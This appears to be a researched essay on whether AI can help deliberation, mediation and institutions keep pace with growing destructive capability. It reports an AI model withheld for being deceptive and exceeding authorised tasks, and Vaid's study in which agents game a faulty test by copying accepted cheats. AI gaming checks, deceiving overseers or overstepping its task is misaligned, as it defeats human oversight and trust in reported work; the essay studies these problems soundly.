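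Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who designed the Habermas Machine, accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a system seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. In the small groups, outside judges had found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those by human mediators. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. People could check the statements at every stage, which should make mistakes easier to find. The final statements may still be bland, because a bold compromise from one table would have to win general approval twice more.

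A statement could also include the points on which the group still disagrees. That would be less inspiring but more useful to whoever has to negotiate next.

Self-selection is harder to fix. Random selection helps, and the Habermas Machine worked about as well in the representative assembly as with online volunteers. A national project inspired by Bowling Green recruited about 2,500 Americans, five from each congressional district. The pollster Scott Rasmussen says they were chosen at random, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide*. But people can still decline an invitation, and those who want a conflict to continue have good reason to refuse.

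The system could also steer people towards a conclusion. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way then moved that way, and found no significant link. But they had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the system was not tested on some of the angriest disputes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. The designers reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it, and can reject any draft.

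The peacebuilders' final vote is a stronger safeguard than a statistical test because suspicious participants can check the count themselves. But the vote cannot restore a good idea that the software discarded earlier, so people from each side also reviewed the questions and draft statements.

Leaders may ignore the result. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action the real test in Bowling Green. Tessler and colleagues want the machine's statements to be proposals for people to discuss, never binding policy. This is a good answer to fears of government by algorithm, but it leaves politicians free to do nothing. Warren County and Taiwan had an advantage because their governments had asked for the public's advice. The peacebuilders were addressing governments that had made them no promises, and The Jordan Times' *Israeli, Palestinian groups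 urge G7 support for two-state solution* (2026) describes Israel's government as vehemently opposed to the idea.

### When the parties have weapons

Most of these results are weak evidence about armed conflict. The people who debated the voting age had no power to change it, and nobody in Bowling Green could gain much by secretly breaking an agreement about the riverfront. The peacebuilders' dialogue is the closest case, and it shows that some people can find common ground across a front line, even when many doubted it. But its participants had chosen to work for peace and had no soldiers under their command.

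Agreement may not be enough to prevent violence. In Pinker's example of two neighbours, both would sincerely endorse a statement that peace is better than war, and deliberation using the Habermas Machine could end in unanimous support for it. But with no state to punish attackers, each neighbour would still do better by attacking.

Deliberation could do more when each side arms mainly out of fear. In the peacebuilders' separate dialogues, each side said what it would never do and what it could not accept from the other. For each of the top three things that Israeli Jews could not accept, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza had named a related limit on their own conduct, and Israeli Jews had done the same for the Palestinians' top three. Learning this about an enemy might make a first strike seem less necessary.

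Agreement would be reassuring only if the answers were honest. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine assumes people give sincere opinions, and that repeated users might learn to manipulate it. A government planning a surprise attack would still endorse peaceful statements. Bridging algorithms can be manipulated too. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted.

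*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a 2026 experiment, comes somewhat closer to real bargaining. Participants were paid to argue over a sale and lost their bonus if they walked away, so they had a reason to settle. But settling a dispute over a sale is much easier than keeping a promise to disarm.

The United Nations has used online dialogues nearer to the fighting. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 on the platform the peacebuilders used, including some that supported ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Libyan participants called for an end to foreign intervention. In October 2020 the warring sides signed a ceasefire that gave foreign fighters three months to leave. Large-scale fighting stopped, but many foreign fighters stayed because nobody could make them leave.

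## Whether AI can make institutions act sooner and on better values

Libya had no institution strong enough to enforce its ceasefire. But even powerful institutions can fail by acting too late or pursuing the wrong goal. Some researchers hope AI could help with both problems by building value-aligned institutions, which act on the considered values of the people they serve rather than on a crude substitute such as clicks or profit.

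### From clicks to values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still do harm, because the owner may want the wrong thing. In its main example, social media, a user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation software measures this as time spent on the platform, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level loses information about what the user wanted, and better AI would only pursue the wrong number more effectively. Full-stack alignment means designing AI systems and the institutions around them together, so that every level preserves people's values.

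Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how economists and AI companies record values. Economists usually record preferences, such as someone choosing A over B. A preference leaves out the reason, so a considered choice looks the same as an addiction, and the rejection of slavery looks like a change of taste. AI companies often write values as text, for example by telling a model to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction could justify either giving them or refusing. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would also record why something matters, when it applies and how it relates to other values.

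Edelman and colleagues suggest that an AI intermediary could bargain with companies on behalf of thousands of customers, and pay the companies according to how much they improve those customers' lives. This is attractive, but a company paid for reported well-being would have a reason to influence the reports. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the unsolved problems.

Edelman and colleagues' proposal for government aims to reduce the response lag. They imagine a company planning a project that will displace many people, whose AI obtains the permits before those people can organise. AI representatives that already knew the residents' values could negotiate limits at the same speed. Nobody yet knows how such representatives could remain accountable while acting too fast for people to supervise them, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

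### The moral graph

The most developed example is the moral graph, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed as a guide for training AI models. They built one as follows:

1. Each participant picks a difficult question, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviews them about what they would pay attention to when answering. If they offer a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves.
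3. GPT-4 drops considerations that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but its intimacy says more about what they care about. The remaining considerations go on a "values card".
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's.
5. Participants read some of these stories and say whether the person became wiser.
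6. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, which applies only in that context.
7. PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, finds the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that is itself highly ranked.

As used here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which helps explain when each should come first. People can judge which value is wiser without agreeing on a complete moral theory.

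Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The arrows were almost entirely consistent, with one small cycle.

The method may also be able to find expertise without anyone naming the experts. The most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This evidence is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

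The main objection is that the stories may have produced the agreement. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and AI-written text is persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest using real people's accounts instead. A simple test would be to give half the participants an equally good story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would be very little evidence that one value is wiser than another.

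The interviews may also remove real disagreement. Some participants first wanted to tell the girl what the Bible says, but ended up with a value about connecting her choice to her own faith. A strict believer might think this left out what mattered in the first answer. However, participants whose first answers were ideological were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about.

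The graph is least useful when one side can gain only at the other's expense. Klingefjord and colleagues' only solutions for such conflicts are voting and giving different groups different models, and neither would help two states that want the same territory. They also tested the method only in the United States.

### What better information can settle

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would be better off with any division that gave A between 50 and 70.

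They may miss such a deal because they disagree about the facts. If A thinks its chance of winning is 80%, it will demand at least 70. If B thinks A's chance is only 50%, it will concede at most 60. A forecasting system that both trusted could bring their estimates closer. Forethought also suggests using AI to explore many possible agreements and how different coalitions would react to each, which human negotiators rarely have time to do.

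Secrecy is another informational obstacle. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose military and commercial secrets. AI inspectors that could be trusted not to leak secrets would answer that objection, but they would also need to recognise a disguised weapons laboratory to answer the other American objection, that inspections would fail to catch cheats.

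Some obstacles would remain even if both sides knew all the facts. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. A could then demand at least 80, leaving B at most 20, so B might prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 30 to it. A could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. A better forecast would make this problem worse by showing B more clearly what was coming. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it blamed Western support for Ukraine, a grievance that more accurate warhead counts also would not have resolved.

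Verification can weaken a conflict of interest if cheating is slow. If building a secret arsenal takes two years and inspectors notice within a month, the other side has time to respond and the cheat gains little. The same inspectors would help much less against a weapon that takes a week to make. Forethought suggests that sufficiently reliable AI could enforce parts of a treaty, but states would first have to give it the power to punish them, and the strongest states have the least reason to agree.

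### AI companies under competition

AI companies are a good test of whether institutions keep to their stated values under competition, because their leaders say they fear catastrophe while racing to build more powerful models. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

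Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, after 29 months. It argued that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that Anthropic had hoped for. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

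In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023. The company may well be right, though, that pausing alone would achieve little.

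The policy still did some good. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that frameworks like it became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company cannot repeal these laws when competition gets harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. These make it easier for outsiders to criticise the company, though not to stop it.

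OpenAI's recent conduct is evidence that a company can hold back without an agreement. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that they had also paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

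That deserves credit, but the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the delay was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. Holding back a model that customers loved but that might help someone make a weapon would be a harder test.

OpenAI's leaders now want AI companies to adopt shared limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests this on private code that it keeps out of training. The score, called loss, is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.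 Companies would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own code, so their losses can't be compared. Loss also doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If companies capped only the earlier stage, they would probably put more effort into the later one, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

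This objection is strong, even though it comes from a competitor. Every company could meet a limit on loss while its models became more capable, just as a platform that measures friendship in clicks can meet its target without improving friendships. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays also name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Better measurement would help the companies check compliance with an agreement, but each would still gain by being the last to slow down.

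### When AI agents staff the institution

An institution acting at AI speed would need AI agents to do much of its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how well such agents keep to a rule when others break it. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the automatic tests was faulty and would fail correct code. Agents were told to report a faulty test and not to write code that tricked it.

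When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights, and so its basic dispositions, were the same in each case. This is much like the effect of norms on people, and it means that testing a model alone may reveal little about how it will behave in an organisation.

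Catching cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated after the same warning once the record marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

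These results don't show that AI institutions must become corrupt. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

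Corrupt AI agents are also easier to replace than corrupt human officials, because an institution can start fresh copies. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

### Beliefs that feed on themselves

If governments use AI to learn what citizens value while citizens ask AI what to think, both could end up learning mostly from the machine. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop could lead a population to become certain of something false. In their model, people gather evidence and tell an AI system what they believe. The system combines their views and reports back, and each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their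 own opinion. The group's confidence grows out of control if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so each trip round the loop multiplies old confidence about fourfold and new evidence soon stops mattering. With both weights at 0.05 the result is 0.25, and the echo fades.

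Whether millions of users are enough to meet the condition depends on how the AI combines their views. If it averages the views of 100 people, λ₁ is 0.01, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also proves only that the group will settle on a wrong number, which could be very close to the right one if people's early errors mostly cancelled out.

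Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people consulting an AI authority about four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good. The group converged on an extreme position on each. However, the same small model played every person and the authority, and they received no new evidence that could correct them.

The researchers' real data come from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over the year among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

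Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe. Less diversity isn't always bad, since opinion about slavery is much less diverse than it was in 1780. But people might agree for no good reason and then stop noticing evidence against their view. Independent fact-checking would help prevent this, as would AI systems that learn from sources other than their users.

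### Institutions that no longer need people

In Pinker's account, early emperors protected their subjects as a farmer protects his cattle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers, in effect, what happens when institutions no longer need people. It argues that economies and governments depend on people, and that this is partly why they serve people reasonably well. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

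If AI did most of the work that companies and governments now need people to do, people might keep the vote but lose much of the power that makes leaders respect it. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because companies and governments would replace people to avoid falling behind competitors that did. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which often neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

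People can normally use one form of power to defend another, but losing one could also weaken the others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby against rules that protect workers. If the state taxed those companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. So an AI system could speed up government responses for years while slowly removing the government's reasons to respond to people at all.

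*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Voters who saw their jobs disappearing might interrupt it while they still had influence. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil states, since it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments look after them, partly because they vote. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when people lose some economic power. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own army, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day, so neither case resembles a society that needs hardly anyone.

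Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing income from AI and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted such limits by itself would give up some of AI's benefits while its rivals kept them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

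## How to measure which is growing faster

An institution can act faster every year and still fall further behind if dangers spread even faster. To tell whether this is happening, we have to compare the two rates, but the obvious comparison doesn't work.

### No common unit

A chart of "wisdom" and "power" can't show which is growing faster, because the answer depends on the scales its author chooses. Suppose that over ten years the number of people a small group could kill rises from a thousand to a million, while the share of countries with a good law on dangerous pathogens rises from 20% to 60%. Destructive capability has grown a thousandfold and protection only threefold. But it is just as reasonable to measure destructive capability in powers of ten, as people do with earthquakes. On that scale it has only doubled, from 3 to 6, so protection is growing faster.

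Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the gap between AI's capabilities and society's control over them as a subtraction, but warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Converting two unrelated indices to a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. A single score for control could also hide a fatal weakness, since a country with excellent computer security but no way to detect an epidemic might still get a respectable average.

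Even on its own, AI capability has no proper scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem. METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards, while Epoch AI's index of benchmark results rises in roughly a straight line, and Lewis thinks they show essentially the same progress on differently stretched axes. If the time horizon were a true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

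In a few cases, both sides can be measured in the same unit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want AI companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A company could give AI tools to randomly chosen researchers in both areas and compare the hours saved. Equal savings would not guarantee equal progress, though, because progress on safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. The comparison also leaves out governments, which might not speed up at all.

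### Comparing dates

Dates are a better basis for comparison. For each danger, researchers could record when the capability first appears, when it reaches many actors, and when an effective safeguard is in force. If the safeguard is working before the capability spreads, protection has kept ahead for that danger.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". The best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster now may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner therefore thinks that keeping such a capability scarce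 forever is unrealistic, but that delaying its spread and forecasting it earlier would both give society more time to prepare.

Faster institutions are not enough if the buffer shrinks too, as in this invented example:

| Months after the capability first appears | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors have it | 24 | 3 |
| An effective safeguard is in force | 36 | 18 |
| Length of the unprotected period | 12 | 15 |

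AI has halved the time institutions take to respond, but the unprotected period is three months longer because the capability now spreads eight times as fast. AI's supporters could still truthfully say that it had sped up institutional change.

The dates are only useful if researchers define them in advance. "Many actors" could mean, say, a thousand people without government support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, so the count should start then. Outsiders may not know that date. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) complained that no mechanism existed for tracking the systems that companies use only in their own research.

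The date a safeguard becomes effective is the hardest to define. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that discourage or prevent dangerous use, those that block or reduce the first harm, and those that limit the damage afterwards. Against an engineered disease, these might be DNA screening, protective masks and a vaccine, each ready at a different time. A law should count only from the day it starts working, which may be years after it comes into force, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

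Sienicki and Sienicki add that a lag does not prove safeguards have failed. An existing restriction may already cover the new capability, or a company may hold a model back until protections are ready.

### A two-year lag at the current pace

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon doubles nearly seven times in two years:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

If legislators took two years to respond to models that could do one-hour tasks, their rule would come into force when models could do 100-hour tasks.

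The hundredfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days implies roughly hundredfold growth, while 89 days implies nearly three hundredfold. Progress on real work may also be slower than on benchmarks. Naam reports that between June and October the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow only about elevenfold in two years.

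These multiples measure task length, not danger. A model might go from one-hour tasks to fifty-hour tasks without making an epidemic more likely, because would-be attackers still lack laboratory skill. A small further improvement might then give them the last thing they need.

The calculation also assumes that the rule stays the same while AI improves. A rule that applied only to a list of named models would soon be useless, but legislators could require stronger protections for any model that passes a test of dangerous ability. The lag would then be the time it takes to run the test. If that took a month, the horizon would grow by only about 21% during the lag. AI companies' safety frameworks already work roughly like this.

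A rule that scales with capability still needs frequent checks. Illinois will require annual audits, but at the current pace the horizon could grow tenfold between audits. Such a rule also can't require a protection that nobody has invented. If the rule is voluntary, a company can drop it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Evidence that AI speeds up change

The most convincing evidence about individuals would come from randomised trials that followed people for at least a year and measured their conduct using court records, payments or other data that don't depend on participants' own answers. Such trials need to be large. If 20% of people on probation normally reoffend within a year, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15%, and about 6,000 to detect a fall to 18%. Attempts at mass murder are far too rare for any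 trial to measure directly, so researchers would have to extrapolate from more common offences.

Governments could test AI tools for institutions by introducing them in stages. Suppose 40 safety regulators adopt an AI system in random order over two years. The average time from the first warning of a hazard to an enforceable rule falls from 400 days to 300 among regulators that have the system, and from 400 to 360 among those still waiting for it. The system has then saved about 60 of the 100 days. The random order matters because the most eager agencies would otherwise adopt first, and they may have been improving anyway. Researchers would also have to check how often courts later overturned the rules, since a regulator can easily work faster by taking less care.

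Faster repair after incidents would also be good evidence, as long as the repair reaches the people at risk. For a software flaw, researchers should count the days until most users have installed the fix. They should also compare flaws of similar difficulty, because an AI that fixed thousands of trivial flaws would lower the average repair time while the dangerous ones remained.

The hardest test for AI-assisted agreements is whether people keep them when they would gain by breaking them. Researchers could study this with fishing quotas. Some groups of boat owners could negotiate their quotas with an AI mediator and others without one, and researchers could then wait for a year when the price of fish jumped. If the groups with the mediator landed less illegal fish that year, AI would have helped people keep an agreement despite a strong incentive to break it. Keeping to a fishing quota is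 still very different from nuclear disarmament, but it is much more similar than agreeing on a unanimous statement about the voting age.

### Evidence against it

Supporters would be more credible if they named, before the trials began, the results that should make them less confident. One such result is an effect that fades. If AI advice changes people's conduct for a month but the change is gone after a year, they would need constant advice to maintain it. This might still be worth having, but it would give whoever runs the adviser a great deal of influence.

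A gain may also be confined to people who were already willing to change. Suppose a city offers an adviser to 1,000 randomly chosen people on probation and 300 of them use it. Of the users, 10% reoffend, compared with 24% of those who declined, so the rate for the whole group is about 20%. If the rate is also 20% among similar people who never received the offer, the adviser had no effect, and people less likely to reoffend were simply more likely to use it. Trials should therefore compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. They should also report results separately for those at highest risk, since a good average could hide a lack of change among the few people who matter most for catastrophe.

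The hopeful view would also be less plausible if groups seeking an advantage adopted these tools well before the institutions meant to restrain those groups did. Researchers could record how soon after a tool's release trading firms, lobbyists and armed forces began using it, and how soon regulators, courts and weapons inspectors did. A gap of a few months might not matter. But if the gap grew with each generation of tools, AI would be strengthening the groups seeking an advantage faster than the institutions meant to restrain them, even if every institution was improving.

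### Misleading measures

Public opinion is a poor guide to moral change. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84% of the questions, most people saw a decline, and they were as likely to see one in 1949 as in 2019. But when pollsters asked about current behavior, such as whether others were helpful or had treated the respondent with respect, the answers hardly changed between 1965 and 2020.

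In another experiment, people thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* repeated that experiment and reproduced all four of its main findings. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, an AI news feed that showed people more good news might convince them that morality was improving without changing anyone's conduct.

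The steady answers about current conduct are better evidence, but they offer little reassurance. They suggest that everyday decency has neither collapsed nor improved much in 55 years. People's willingness to let a stranger go ahead in a queue is also weak evidence of what a government would do with a new weapon.

A count of new laws is even easier to inflate. Legislation takes less work to draft with AI, so the number of laws could rise quickly without any increase in inspectors, and many unenforced laws may have less effect than one good law that is enforced. A better measure would be how often inspections happen and how many of the inspected companies comply.

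AI models' scores on ethics tests are misleading for a different reason. They measure the answers a model can give, but what matters is what people do after reading them. For the reason Lewis gives, a rise from 60% to 90% would not mean that the model had become 50% wiser, let alone that its users had. Developers can also raise scores by training a model on questions like those in the test.

### What a few quiet years reveal

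Perhaps the most tempting measure is the absence of catastrophe. Suppose AI advisers come into wide use, five years pass without a disaster, and their supporters take the credit. The chance of five quiet years is (1 − r)^5, where r is the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 59.0% |

A few years without a catastrophe tell us almost nothing about the annual risk. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should, after five such years, still give the 1% figure a probability of about 49%. Ruling out a constant annual risk of 1% by the usual statistical standard would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would change long before then. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a long record without one would be unreliable evidence of safety, since nobody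 would survive to record it.

Smaller failures happen often enough that measuring them would not take centuries. For example, authorized testers could send companies that make DNA to order 1,000 disguised orders that they ought to refuse. If 100 got through one year and 10 the next, the screening would be about a tenth as likely to miss orders of that kind. The test would not cover tricks that the testers had not thought of.
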